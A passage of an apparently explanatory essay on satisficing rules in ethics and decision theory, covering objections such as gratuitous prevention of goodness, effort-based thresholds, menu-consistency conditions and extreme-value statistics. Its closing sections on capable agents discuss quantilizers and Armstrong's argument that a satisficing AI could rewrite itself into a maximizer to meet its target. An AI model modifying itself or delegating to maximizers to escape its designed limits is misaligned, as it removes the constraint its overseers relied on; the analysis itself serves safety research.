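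Because of these cases, Hurka thinks the right rule depends on the kind of value, and he pairs a fixed level with pleasure but maximizing with achievement. He points out that we tell people to be happy, not to be as happy as they can be, whereas the Olympic motto includes "faster", not "reasonably fast". All of Slote's examples in favour of satisficing also concern pleasures, from an afternoon snack to the pot of gold that a fairy-tale hero can wish for. This is fairly weak evidence, and Hurka claims only that the balance of intuitions favours a different rule for each kind of value. But it suggests that, when considering a fixed level, it is useful to ask whether anything above it still matters.

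### Replacing 100 with 20

Bradley's objection doesn't depend on the kind of value. He raises it against the fixed-level, margin and range versions of satisficing alike.

Suppose the fixed level is 20 and the outcome will be worth 100 if the agent does nothing. The agent intervenes for no reason and brings about an outcome worth 20 instead. This act is right under the fixed-level version because 20 reaches the level. Bradley calls such acts "gratuitous prevention of goodness".

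The objection applies to any rule that accepts even one option worse than the best, including comparative and percentile rules. Such a rule depends only on how much the outcomes are worth, so it still permits the worse outcome when the best would happen by itself and the agent has to go out of their way to bring about the worse one. Requiring every individual, rather than the total, to reach a level doesn't help, because the agent may still bring people down to that level.

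The objection therefore applies to every kind of outcome threshold, but how much good the agent may destroy depends on the rule. In the table, doing nothing leads to an outcome worth 100, and no option is better.

| Rule | Setting | Worst outcome the agent may put in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | L = 20 | 20 |
| Margin | ε = 10 | 90 |
| Fraction | c = 0.9 | 90 |
| Range, with a worst option of 0 | r = 0.1 | 90 |
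| Range, with a worst option of −900 | r = 0.1 | 0 |
| Top share | q = 5% | any value, if better options have less than 5% of the weight |

Only the margin rule limits the loss to an amount chosen in advance.

Rogers thinks Bradley misread Hurka, who considers how good the situation is before the act. Having no duty to improve a good situation is different from having permission to make it worse. The share-of-improvement rule can reflect this difference if it measures improvement from what would happen if the agent did nothing. In Bradley's example, doing nothing yields 100, which is also the best achievable value, so the cutoff is 100 and the agent must leave things alone.

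Measuring from the situation before the act doesn't work as well. If things stand at 20 and are about to rise to 100 by themselves, a 70% share of the gain puts the cutoff at 76, so the agent may stop the rise there. Rogers found a similar problem with a rule that only forbids leaving a good situation worse than it was. In his example, Smith eats a cookie, but if he had left it alone, he would have had the same pleasure and other people would have had more. The rule allows this because Smith hasn't made anything worse than it was, even though he has prevented an improvement that would otherwise have happened.

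### The trolley and the 90% rule

A threshold measured from what happens if the agent does nothing gives no protection when doing nothing leads to disaster. Turri's *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* describes in detail a case of this kind that the philosopher Tim Mulgan devised. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. None of her options requires any sacrifice from her.

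| Mary's choice | Passengers saved | Bob | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | 10 | lives | 10 |
| Shoot Bob, so that his body stops the trolley | 10 | dies | 9 |
| Throw the light sandbag | 8 | lives | 8 |
| Throw Bob | 9 | dies | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | lives | 0 |

Mary should clearly throw the heavy sandbag. A percentage rule needs a zero point, and if that is doing nothing, a 90% rule also lets her shoot Bob. It therefore permits murder but forbids the less effective rescue of throwing the light sandbag. A rule that permits any option within one life of the best gives the same result, as does one that permits the top 40% of the five options, weighted equally. A fixed threshold of 8 permits both ways of killing Bob.

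We could keep the threshold and count a killing as worse than a death that Mary fails to prevent. If killing Bob counts as five lives lost, shooting him is worth 5 out of 10 and fails the 90% rule. But with 100 passengers, it is worth 95 out of 100 and passes again.

Requiring more than 90% would exclude the murder in Mary's case, but it would also make the rule more demanding. Slater presents this as a dilemma in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* A threshold that rarely permits less than the best is hardly less demanding than maximizing, but one that often permits less than the best also permits abhorrent acts. If a person could give away $50,000 and the good done is proportional to the gift, a 90% rule demands $45,000. A 10% rule demands only $5,000, but it would also let someone save ten passengers by killing nine bystanders.

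Weber (2025) argues in *When Enough Is Not Enough* that no outcome threshold, absolute or relative, can avoid this problem, because the value of an outcome isn't proportional to the burden of bringing it about. A low threshold lets people skip nearly effortless acts with wonderful results, and a high one can require a great sacrifice for a barely better result. The main replies to Bradley and Mulgan therefore take the burden on the agent into account.

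### Excusing only real sacrifices

Turri proposes that an outcome is good enough only if it is no worse than anything the agent could have achieved "without sacrificing something of appreciable personal importance". This condition deals with both of the original cases. Bradley's agent loses nothing by leaving the outcome at 100, and Mary loses nothing by throwing the heavy sandbag, so any worse outcome is not good enough.

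Turri then imagines that Mary has a weak spine and that throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. He replies that his condition is only a necessary one, so it doesn't imply that she may throw the light sandbag, and that it isn't clear whether she must accept paralysis. But the case is worse for his condition than this reply suggests. Mary can still shoot Bob without sacrificing anything, which leads to one death instead of the two that follow from throwing the light sandbag. Shooting Bob therefore gives the best outcome available without a sacrifice, and the condition rules out the light sandbag because its outcome is worse. Mary must then choose between paralysis and murder, unless killing Bob counts as a sacrifice for her or as something worse than an ordinary death.

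The size of the sacrifice also matters. Bradley considered a version that excuses an agent from doing better whenever doing so would leave the agent worse off. The agent then always has a reason for not doing better, so the loss isn't gratuitous, but the reason may be trivial. An agent could let a stranger lose a leg to avoid being scratched, if the result still reached the required level.

Rogers calls this an inappropriate prevention of goodness. To rule it out, he requires the agent's sacrifice to be significant compared with what is at stake. His final version also excuses people from improvements that aren't appreciably better, given the effort they take. In his example, Trent is relaxing on a bench and would get a little extra pleasure from a candy bar at a nearby stand. The effort of walking there is enough to make staying on the bench permissible.

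Rogers's rule forbids shooting Bob even if throwing the heavy sandbag would be a small sacrifice for Mary. But he gives no exact way to decide when a sacrifice is comparatively significant, so two careful people could apply the rule to the same options and accept different ones. Mulgan also objected that theories like these are no longer consequentialist, because permissibility depends on the agent's sacrifice and not just on outcomes. Whether they are consequentialist hardly matters to someone who just wants acceptable verdicts, but an agent applying them has to know how burdensome each option is as well as its value.

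### A limit on effort

Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* replaces the outcome threshold with a limit on burden. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself. If the acceptable limit is 10 units of effort, for example, an act within that limit must do at least as much good as every other act within it.

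| Option | Effort | Good done | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | No, because B is better and within the limit |
| B | 8 | 60 | Yes |
| C | 15 | 70 | No, because D is better for the same effort |
| D | 15 | 90 | Yes |

Option C is forbidden even though it does more good than B, which is permitted. An agent who makes more effort than morality requires is still not allowed to waste that effort. Bradley's agent has to leave the outcome worth 100 alone, because leaving it alone takes no effort.

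Chappell uses "effort" to mean willpower, not loss of welfare. He compares someone who must decide to donate a large part of their savings with someone who set up the same donation while sleepwalking and only has to leave it in place. The cost is the same, but the first person needs more willpower. Similarly, regular exercise can be good for a lazy person and still feel demanding.

The limit is the amount of effort a person must be willing to make to show adequate concern for others, so it differs from person to person. Chappell leaves the definition of "adequate" to a theory of blame. A selfish person has to try harder to show adequate concern, so their limit is higher and they can't use their selfishness as an excuse. If they become more caring and need only a quarter of the effort, their limit falls to a quarter of what it was.

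Chappell thinks the most serious objection is that the rule seems to forbid hobbies. The willpower someone uses to train for a marathon could nearly always do more good elsewhere. He replies that giving up all such projects for life would take enormous effort, even if giving up one wouldn't. He calls this reply promising but not decisive.

#### Two children and a cold

Slater's objection to Chappell starts from an example by the philosopher Joe Horton. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting your arms be crushed, or save both by letting your arms be crushed. Most people would say that you may do nothing, but that if you let your arms be crushed, you must save both children, and Chappell's rule implies the same.

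Slater then gives the second child a cold that you would catch, which makes it very slightly harder to bring yourself to save both. Saving one child is now the best you can do at its exact level of effort, so the rule permits it. The rule can also permit a slightly easier option that includes a murder. Chappell said that nobody may pass up a huge good to avoid a little extra effort, and suggested adjusting the limit to prevent this. But the limit in this case is zero, since nobody would blame you for keeping your arms.

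One repair is to compare each act with others that take roughly the same effort. Suppose £50 saves one child, £100 saves two, and any gift from £50 to £99 feels about equally hard to make. A single comparison then rules out giving £50, because £99 would save the child and buy some toys, but it doesn't require the donor to add the extra pound that would save a second child. If the donor has to repeat the comparison at each new level, the required gift can grow until it is extremely demanding.

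Another repair is to forbid an act only if an alternative that takes similar effort would do *significantly* more good. Slater points out that this brings back Hurka's distinction between absolute and relative thresholds. If "significantly" is relative, killing Bob may not count as a significant loss when the trolley carries 1,000 people. If it is absolute, one life is always significant, so a generous donor must keep giving as long as a few more dollars would save another, while people who do only the minimum would face no such demand.

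Slater finds it more promising to divide the extra good by the extra effort, but describes a problem case. A woman who hates Bob can go to either a gun or a sandbag, but she will lose her legs on the way to either one, so she is permitted to do nothing. Her hatred makes going to the sandbag far harder for her than going to the gun. Choosing the sandbag over the gun therefore produces little extra good per unit of extra effort, and the rule permits her to kill Bob.

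#### A ratio without a limit

Weber keeps the ratio and drops the limit on effort. His rule forbids an act a if a better option takes no more effort or sacrifice, or if some better but more burdensome option b has a ratio of at least t, where

ratio = (U(b) − U(a)) / (burden of b − burden of a).

We can think of this as a margin rule whose margin changes with each comparison. An act may fall short of a better option by any amount less than t times the burden it saves, so the margin is zero if it saves no burden.

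Suppose that saving a child is worth 100, losing your arms is a burden of 100, the cold adds a burden of 1 if you save the second child, and t is 5. Saving both children instead of neither has a benefit-to-burden ratio of 200/101, or about 2, which is below t, so you may do nothing. Saving both instead of one has a ratio of 100/1, which is above t, so you may not save just one. Chappell's rule does not produce this verdict.

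Weber's rule also excuses people from small favours, such as carrying a spare bouquet through bad weather to a neighbour who would enjoy it only slightly. But morality can require any sacrifice if enough is at stake. Someone stuck on a railway track must accept being run over if the only way to survive is to blow up a full train.

The rule sets no firm limit on what morality can ask, though some people turned to satisficing because they wanted one. If every €50 saves a life and the first €50 is obligatory, so is the next, as long as the ratio stays above t. The philosopher Ulla Wessels proposed a "bulk discount" for people who already carry heavy burdens. Weber thinks this is unnecessary because money matters more to people as they have less of it, so each further €50 is a greater burden anyway. He doesn't suggest a value for t, and the rule's demands depend heavily on it.

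The woman who hates Bob is still a problem. With t = 5 and a life worth 100, the rule permits her to kill him if sparing him would add more than 20 to her burden. One solution is to use the burden on a typical person, who has no wish to kill Bob. Slater objects that this gives up one of the main reasons for considering effort, which was to respond to what is hard for the actual agent. Someone writing a practical rule might reasonably accept that loss.

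### Would any lower threshold help?

Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, doubts that lowering the threshold makes a moral theory less demanding. A satisficing theory may no longer require a person to give away most of their income, but it can still imply that they have most reason to do so. Case compares a theory that is demanding only in its requirements to a burdensome law that nobody enforces and everyone considers useless. If demandingness depends on what people have most reason to do, then setting the threshold as a level, a margin or a ratio makes no difference to how demanding the theory is.

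Chappell and Weber both allow for the view that people have most reason to do what is best, and use the threshold to decide when someone deserves blame for doing less. Case is suspicious of this move and finds it unclear whether two theories that differ only about blame differ in how demanding they are. The dispute is about what a moral requirement is, so it doesn't affect a threshold that only determines when an agent may stop.

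Another doubt is whether these replies defend satisficing at all. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, distinguishes two ways of knowingly choosing less than the best. Some people aim for the best but settle for less because of another consideration, such as a promise to their family or someone's rights. A satisficer in Tucker's strict sense chooses the lesser option because "good enough" is all they want. Turri, Rogers, Chappell and Weber all excuse a shortfall by citing sacrifice or effort, so their arguments support only the first kind of choice. Tucker finds no good argument for the second kind, although he thinks the three best-known objections to it fail.

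Tucker considers only cases in which the agent knows all the options and how they rank. Simon's house seller lacks this knowledge and must answer each offer before seeing the next, so Bradley's objection doesn't count against using a fixed level to decide when to stop searching. If the seller has two offers in hand, a second rule against choosing an option when a better one is already known and is no harder to take can deal with the objection. This rule requires no extra searching, but it would defeat the purpose of a quantilizer, which is meant to avoid always taking the highest-scoring option.

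## What each threshold does when options are added or removed

A rule that gives sensible results on one menu can give odd results on another. On the original ten-option menu, a level of 70, a margin of 30, a fraction of 0.7, a range rule with r = 0.3 and a top share of 30% all accept the options worth 71, 86 and 100. The table shows what each rule accepts after four separate changes to that menu. All options have equal weight.

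| Rule | Add one worth 200 | Add ten worth 0 | Add one worth −900 | Remove 71, 86 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 71, 86, 100, 200 | 71, 86, 100 | 71, 86, 100 | none |
| Margin | 200 | 71, 86, 100 | 71, 86, 100 | 34, 47, 58 |
| Fraction | 200 | 71, 86, 100 | 71, 86, 100 | 47, 58 |
| Range | 200 | 71, 86, 100 | all ten originals | 47, 58 |
| Top share | 71, 86, 100, 200 | 34, 47, 58, 71, 86, 100 | 58, 71, 86, 100 | 34, 47, 58 |

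The option worth 200 raises the margin cutoff to 170 and the fraction cutoff to 140, so no other option passes. The option worth 100, previously the best on the menu, is now unacceptable under both rules, although its value has not changed. Under the top-share rule it drops from first to second and still passes easily.

Adding ten worthless options puts an option worth 34 in the top 30%, as adding ten extra copies of the option worth 2 did earlier, but it doesn't change what the other rules accept. Adding the option worth −900 affects the range rule most. The gap between best and worst becomes 1,000, so the largest allowed shortfall becomes 300 and the cutoff falls to −200. Even the option worth 2 then passes.

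These differences also matter when a value is wrong. If the 200 is a typing error, the margin, fraction and range rules reject every correctly recorded option. If the −900 is an error, the range rule accepts every other option. The top-share rule is much less sensitive, because one wrong value moves any other option by at most one place in the ranking. A wrong value does not affect which of the other options meet the fixed level. All five rules accept the option recorded as 200, even if that value is an error.

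### A consistency condition

Economists have a standard test for rules that an agent applies to more than one menu. If an option is acceptable on a large menu, it should also be acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. Removing other options doesn't make this one worse or give it new competitors. In symbols, if C(A) is the acceptable set on menu A, and A is part of a larger menu B, then

C(B) ∩ A ⊆ C(A).

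*Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson 2005) calls this condition "contraction" and traces it to the statistician Herman Chernoff, with a precursor in John Nash's work. Many economists know it as property α, Amartya Sen's name for it.

The fixed-level rule meets the condition because its cutoff doesn't depend on the menu. The margin rule meets it because removing options never raises U* and so never raises the cutoff. The fraction rule meets it for the same reason when values are positive. If the best value is negative, no option passes the fraction rule, so it meets the condition only trivially. The share-of-improvement rule also meets the condition, provided the starting point stays the same.

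The range rule violates the condition, since the option worth 2 is acceptable only when the option worth −900 is on the menu. The top-share rule violates it too, since the option worth 34 is acceptable only when the ten worthless options are on the menu.

Under the top-share rule, adding options can also make an acceptable option fail without changing which option is best. Suppose we add options worth 98 and 99 to the original menu. The best option is still worth 100, but four of the twelve options are now better than the one worth 71, so it fails. Under the other four rules, adding options can make an acceptable option fail only if a new option is better than the current best.

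Both problems disappear if the reference distribution doesn't change with the menu. For example, a university might admit anyone who would have ranked in the top 30% of last year's applicants. The cutoff is then the same whoever applies this year, so in practice it is an absolute threshold.

#### Screening in batches

The condition is useful when a menu is too long to judge all at once. Suppose one person screens the five options worth 47 to 100 and another screens the five worth 2 to 34. With a margin of 30, the first accepts 71, 86 and 100, and the second accepts 5, 11, 20 and 34. A second round among the accepted options leaves 71, 86 and 100, the same options one person would accept from the whole menu. This always works for the margin rule, because the best option overall is accepted in its own batch and so sets the same cutoff in the second round as it would for the whole menu.

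With a top share of 30%, the first person accepts only 86 and 100, and the second accepts 20 and 34. The option worth 71 is lost, even though it is in the top 30% of the whole menu, and a second round among the accepted options cannot recover it. It is also lost under the range rule.

#### Two rules that reduce to a margin

Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, studied agents whose margin may vary from menu to menu but never shrinks when options are added. The range rule is an example, since its margin is r times the gap between the best and worst options, which can't shrink as the menu grows. Frick proved that if such an agent also meets the consistency condition, which the range rule does not, a single margin can account for all its choices.

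The catch is that this margin may apply to a different scale of value. The fraction rule, for instance, becomes a margin rule when we take logarithms of positive values, because U(a) ≥ c × U* is the same as

ln U(a) ≥ ln U* − ln(1/c).

A fixed level L with the clause "otherwise maximize" is equivalent to a margin of zero on a scale that counts everything above L as worth exactly L, so the agent picks whatever is best on that scale. On the original scale, however, a change in U* moves the threshold set by a margin but not the fixed level.

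A second condition, Sen's property β, distinguishes a true margin from optimizing. It requires that if two options are both acceptable on a menu, adding options must leave both acceptable or neither. A margin of 30 violates this. On the ten-option menu it accepts both 71 and 100, but adding an option worth 120 raises the cutoff to 90, so only 100 of the two remains acceptable. An optimizer never separates two such options, because it accepts both only if they are equally good. According to Frick, the choices in this class that satisfy both conditions are exactly those of the classical optimizer. So from choices alone, an observer couldn't rule out that an agent with a fixed level L and an "otherwise maximize" clause was an optimizer indifferent to differences above L.

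#### When people break the condition

Tyson suggests that people may break the condition because they notice fewer of their own preferences when a menu is more complex. In one example, four options are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. A person offered all four accepts any of the top three, but accepts only the best once the option worth 0 is removed. The person notices that the option worth 3 is better than the option worth 1 on the short menu, but not on the long one.

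Economists call this choice overload. Frick cites experiments in which people who chose from longer lists, such as lists of houses, did worse by the standards they had stated beforehand. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) proves that, for the threshold models it studies, overload occurs if and only if the consistency condition fails.

Confusion may explain why a person's threshold drops when the menu is long, but it isn't a reason to design a rule that way. Someone who deliberately accepts a fixed top share of the options needs another reason, such as having room for only 30% of applicants.

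### When the menu grows

Menus often grow by thousands of options at a time, as when a company receives more applications or a computer generates more designs. Suppose the values of N options are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of them improves slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for its expected value,

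(0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴,

which is accurate for up to 100 million draws. It gives about 3.24 for 1,000 draws and 4.87 for a million, where the exact figure is 4.86. Multiplying the number of options by a thousand therefore raises the expected best by only half.

The next table uses these expected values in place of U*.

| Rule | Cutoff, N = 1,000 | Options accepted | Cutoff, N = 1,000,000 | Options accepted |
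|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of 2 | 2 | 23 | 2 | 22,750 |
| Margin of 0.5 | 2.74 | 3 | 4.36 | 6 or 7 |
| Fraction of 0.8 | 2.59 | 5 | 3.89 | 50 |
| Range, r = 0.1 | 2.59 | 5 | 3.89 | 50 |
| Top 1% | 2.33 | 10 | 2.33 | 10,000 |

The fixed level and the top share accept the same proportion of options however long the menu is, so an agent that draws options at random finds an acceptable one just as quickly on the long menu as on the short one. If a margin stays the same, acceptable options become rarer as the menu grows. With a margin of 0.5, about one option in 330 is acceptable on the short menu and about one in 150,000 on the long one.

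A level of 2.33 and a top share of 1% accept the same options here only because the new draws come from the same distribution as the old ones. If every value rose by one standard deviation, a level of 2 would accept 16% of options instead of 2.3%, while a top share of 1% would still accept 1%.

The result for the fraction rule depends on where zero is. If the mean were 10 instead of 0, the rule with a fraction of 0.8 would accept about 280 of 1,000 options and about 29,000 of a million. The margin and range rules would accept the same numbers as with a mean of 0.

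#### The best option varies too

The value of the best option varies from sample to sample. Its standard deviation is about 0.35 for 1,000 draws and 0.25 for a million, by another formula from Balakrishnan and colleagues. This variation raises the average number of acceptable options, because an unusually low best value adds many more options than an unusually high one removes. With a margin of 0.5, on average between 4 and 5 options out of 1,000 are acceptable, and about 10 out of a million. With a fraction of 0.8, the averages are about 6 out of 1,000 and about 64 out of a million.

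A simpler estimate of the best value is √(2 ln N), which *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists as an upper bound on the expected maximum. For 1,000 draws it gives 3.72, well above the expected maximum of 3.24. If the threshold is set 0.5 below 3.72, fewer than one option in 1,000 passes on average, so an agent using this estimate would often accept nothing.

### How crowded the top is

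Whether a margin becomes easier or harder to satisfy on a long menu depends on how many options have values close to the best. Statisticians call these near-maxima. Pakes and Steutel (1997), in *On the number of records near the maximum*, worked out how many to expect when values vary continuously, and later papers covered the remaining cases. The number depends mainly on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly options become rarer as their value rises.

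The table gives the average number of acceptable options, including the best one, for four distributions. The margin is 0.1 for the uniform distribution, where all values lie between 0 and 1, and 0.5 for the others. In the power-law case, the share of options worth more than x is 1/x².

| Distribution of values | Margin, N = 1,000 | Margin, N = 1,000,000 | Fraction of 0.8, N = 1,000 | Fraction of 0.8, N = 1,000,000 |
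|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 101 | 100,001 | 201 | 200,001 |
| Normal | 4 to 5 | 10 | 6 | 64 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.7 | 15 |
| Power law | 1.04 | 1.001 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

#### Values with a ceiling

For N options with values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, Daly (2025, *Approximations for the number of maxima and near-maxima in independent data*) gives the average number within a distance a of the best as 1 + aN − aᴺ. The last term is negligible when N is large, so the count grows roughly in proportion to N. The best of 1,000 options is worth about 0.999, so adding more can barely raise it, and a margin of 0.1 behaves like a fixed threshold of 0.9.

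The best option approaches the ceiling more slowly if good options are rare. The lecture notes *Extremes and Records* (2019) show how the speed depends on the shape of the distribution's upper end. For example, if the share of options within y of the ceiling is y³, the best of 1,000 options is on average 0.09 below the ceiling, and the best of a million is 0.009 below. On a menu of 1,000 such options, a margin of 0.1 isn't yet equivalent to a fixed level.

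Whole-number scores can also produce exact ties for first place. Suppose each player tosses a coin until it comes up tails, and the player with the most tosses wins. Daly's approximation implies that about 1.44 players share first place on average, whether there are a thousand players or a million.

#### Values without a ceiling

With exponential values, the number of options within a fixed distance *a* of the best doesn't depend on the length of the menu. Dembińska, Stepanov and Wesołowski (2007), in *How Many Observations Fall in a Neighborhood of an Order Statistic?*, show that the number of other options within this distance follows an essentially geometric distribution. The probability that there are none is e⁻ᵃ, and the average count, including the best itself, is eᵃ. For a distance of 0.5, these are 61% and 1.65. The average also approaches eᵃ for the Gumbel distribution, whose upper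 tail is similar. In Daly's simulations with only 20 Gumbel draws and distances of up to 0.2, a geometric distribution gave every probability to within a quarter of a percentage point.

Normal values thin out faster than exponential ones, so the best options get closer together as the menu grows. Power-law values thin out more slowly, so the gap between the best option and the others widens. In the power-law case in the table, the best of 1,000 options is worth about 56 on average and the best of a million about 1,772. With a margin of 0.5, a second option hardly ever qualifies, so the agent has to find the best one. *A note on the number of records near the maximum* gives an exact condition on the tail for this to happen.

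The fraction rule works better when values follow a power law. Taking logarithms turns power-law values into exponential ones and the fraction into a fixed margin, so the average number of acceptable options stays constant as options are added. If the tail falls as 1/xᵅ, a fraction c gives an average of c⁻ᵅ acceptable options, or 1.56 for c = 0.8 and α = 2. The top-share rule always leaves plenty of acceptable options, but some are far worse than the best. With α = 2 and a million options, the top 1% starts at a value of 10, which is less than 1% of the average best value, 1,772.

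#### Finding out which case applies

Sabhapandit and Majumdar, in *Density of near-extreme events*, measure how isolated the best value is, partly by the gap between it and the second best. With exponential values, this gap averages 1 on a menu of any length. With normal values it shrinks as the menu grows, and with the power law it grows from about 28 for 1,000 options to about 886 for a million. Someone with a large sample of options can divide it into batches of different sizes and compare the average gaps. If the gap grows with batch size, a margin set on a short menu will probably be too strict on a long one.

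Sabhapandit and Majumdar tested their theory on a reconstruction of 4,000 years of summer temperatures on the Yamal Peninsula in Siberia. They divided the record into blocks of 100 or 1,000 years and examined how many summers came close to the hottest one in each block. The results agreed fairly well with the prediction for independent normal values.

The values of real options are often correlated, for example when two designs share most of their parts. In Sabhapandit and Majumdar's simulations of normally distributed values, even correlations that faded slowly along the sequence made no noticeable difference once the sequence was long enough. But according to *Extremes and Records*, no general theory covers strongly correlated values. When a menu consists mainly of variations on a few designs, counting the near-maxima in a sample is safer than relying on these formulas.

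### Menus with no best option

Some imaginary menus have no best option. Suppose a fairy-tale hero may ask for any number of gold coins, and more coins are always better. Whatever number he names, he could have asked for one more. Tucker discusses a similar case, in which a genie offers any degree of well-being. The philosopher Roy Sorensen holds that every choice in such cases is irrational, because there is always a better one. Many others, including Slote, think it is obviously rational to name some very large amount.

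If someone can wish for any number of coins, no wish satisfies the margin, fraction or range rule. A wish for x coins fails a margin of 30 because it is 31 short of a wish for x + 31, and it fails a fraction of 0.7 because it is only half of a wish for 2x. No wish satisfies the range rule because the gap between the best and worst options has no limit.

A fixed level does better because a hero who needs 70 coins can ask for 70 or any larger number. Bradley would object that asking for more takes no extra effort, but the same objection applies to every wish on this menu. Tucker wouldn't count him as a satisficer in the strict sense, since the hero may want as many coins as he can get and stop only because the menu has no end.

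A menu can also have no best option even though its values approach a limit. Suppose the options are worth 99, 99.9, 99.99 and so on, approaching 100 without reaching it. An optimizer has no best option to choose, but the margin and fraction rules work if we use the limit in place of U*. With a margin of 30, every option passes.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gave a counterexample in which a fixed level fails on a menu of this kind. If the options are worth 69, 69.9, 69.99 and so on, none of them reaches a level of 70. Bradley's clause "otherwise maximize" doesn't help, because no option is the best. The agent therefore has no permissible choice, even though nearly every option is very close to 70.

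Combining two rules solves this problem, so that the agent can accept something on every menu, even one with no best option. The agent can accept any option that reaches L or is within ε of the upper limit of the menu's values, where ε > 0. If the values have no upper limit, some option reaches L, and if they do have one, some option comes within ε of it.

The top-share rule also works on a menu without a best option, but somebody has to specify the reference distribution. The weights must sum to 1, so they can't all be equal when the hero can ask for any whole number of coins, because the total would be infinite if they were positive and zero otherwise. The weights have to shrink toward zero as the wishes grow, and the cutoff depends on how fast they shrink. If a wish for n coins has weight 1/2ⁿ, the top 5% begins at 5 coins. If it has weight 1/(n(n + 1)), the top 5% begins at 20.

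## What each threshold asks of a more capable agent

An agent can become more capable either by being able to carry out new plans, for example because it has more money or faster computers, or by getting better at judging the plans it already had. New plans usually raise U*, the best achievable value. Better judgement doesn't change U*, but the agent makes fewer mistakes about which plans meet the threshold.

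### More plans within reach

Suppose the values of an agent's plans are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The agent then gains many new plans, so the values are now spread evenly from 0 to 10,000, but the plans that people would think of still range in value from 0 to 100.

| Rule | Setting | Cutoff when U* = 100 | Cutoff when U* = 10,000 | New cutoff as a share of U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | L = 95 | 95 | 95 | 0.95% |
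| Margin | ε = 5 | 95 | 9,995 | 99.95% |
| Fraction | c = 0.95 | 95 | 9,500 | 95% |
| Top share of people's plans | q = 5% | 95 | 95 | 0.95% |
| Top share of the agent's own plans | q = 5% | 95 | 9,500 | 95% |

Under the margin rule, the agent can still fall short of the best value by at most 5, but it now has to achieve 99.95% of that value instead of 95%. The share of plans that pass drops from 5% to 0.05%. The designer may want this, since a loss of 5 could matter as much as it did before. But the margin no longer keeps the agent from pushing its score to an extreme, if that was its purpose.

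The fraction rule now allows a shortfall of 500 instead of 5, and 5% of plans still pass. But the cutoff is now 95 times the value of the best plan that existed when the designer chose the fraction, so none of the plans the designer could have examined at the time would pass. A range rule with r = 0.05 gives the same result if the worst plan is worth 0.

With a fixed level, the agent doesn't have to score any higher than before, but about 99% of the plans now pass. An agent that picks at random among acceptable plans used to get 97.5 on average and now gets about 5,050. One that searches familiar plans first may behave exactly as before. A fixed level gives the agent no reason to prefer an extreme plan, but doesn't rule one out.

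If the reference distribution consists of people's plans, the top-share cutoff stays at 95, and a new plan worth 10,000 easily passes it. A quantilizer is more restrictive because it also draws its choices from that distribution, so it never chooses a plan that no person would try. If the distribution instead describes what people would do with the agent's new tools, the cutoff rises as the tools improve. Designers should therefore specify whether anyone will update the distribution.

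### Better judgement of the same plans

Suppose the plans' true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in each estimate also has a standard deviation of 1. An agent with a fixed level of 2 that takes its estimates at face value accepts 7.9% of the plans, but their true average is only 1.3 because the agent overestimated many of them. If the agent learns to measure values exactly, the same level becomes stricter in practice, and the agent accepts 2.3% of the plans, with an average of 2.4.

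A more careful agent allows for errors in its estimates. With this much noise, its best guess of a plan's value is half the estimate, so it accepts only the 0.23% of plans with estimates of at least 4. If it could measure plans exactly, it would accept about ten times as many.

Under the margin and fraction rules, better judgement can lead an agent to accept plans it would previously have rejected. A careful agent bases its cutoff on an upper bound on U*. As its estimates improve, that bound falls towards U*, which lowers the cutoff.

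If the reference distribution gives every plan equal weight, a quantilizer with q = 1% gets an average true value of about 1.9 from the noisy estimates and 2.7 from exact ones. Its hidden harm is limited to 1/q times that of the reference distribution in both cases, because the limit doesn't depend on how accurately the agent ranks the plans. More accurate ranking may still bring the actual harm closer to the limit if the plans with the highest true value are also the harmful ones.

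### Handing the job to a maximizer

A capable enough agent may be able to rewrite its own program or build other agents. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that this undermines the safety of a fixed threshold. In his example, an agent is satisfied once the expected number of paperclips reaches 9, so it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. An agent that maximized a capped score, such as the number of paperclips up to 9, would have a reason to keep counting them to remove any remaining doubt.

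The trouble is that the satisficer has an easy way to reach its level, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. If E stands for expected value, then

E(U, with an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, with an agent that satisfices U),

because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. The exception is a world in which others punish agents for being maximizers. If the direct route to the level is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the rewrite is the easier option. Armstrong concludes that without a very well-designed ban on such moves, we should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

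The inequality shows that becoming a maximizer is at least as good a way to reach the level as remaining a satisficer, but not that the agent would prefer to become one. Several commenters pointed out that a satisficer that already expects to reach its level has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that remaining a satisficer might not be enough to reach it.

#### A game show

A commenter called BruceyB gave a case where it isn't enough. Sally's threshold is an expected 9 paperclips, and she is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10.

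As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. If she were a maximizer, she would hold out for 10 and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can therefore reach her level only by rewriting herself as a maximizer.

This happens because Sally applies her level to one move at a time. If she applied it to whole strategies, she could choose "refuse the 9" at the start and stick to it without rewriting herself. Armstrong concludes that such a satisficer already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. That is true in this game only because the level equals the value of the best strategy. If the level were 8.5, both strategies would meet it, and Sally could choose either.

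A margin doesn't fully avoid the problem. With a margin of 1, taking the 9 is acceptable both as a move and as a strategy, since 8.5 is within 1 of 9. But an agent that gives up 1 at each of ten choices in a row ends up 10 below the best, so it fails its own test for the whole plan unless it commits in advance.

#### Delegation without self-modification

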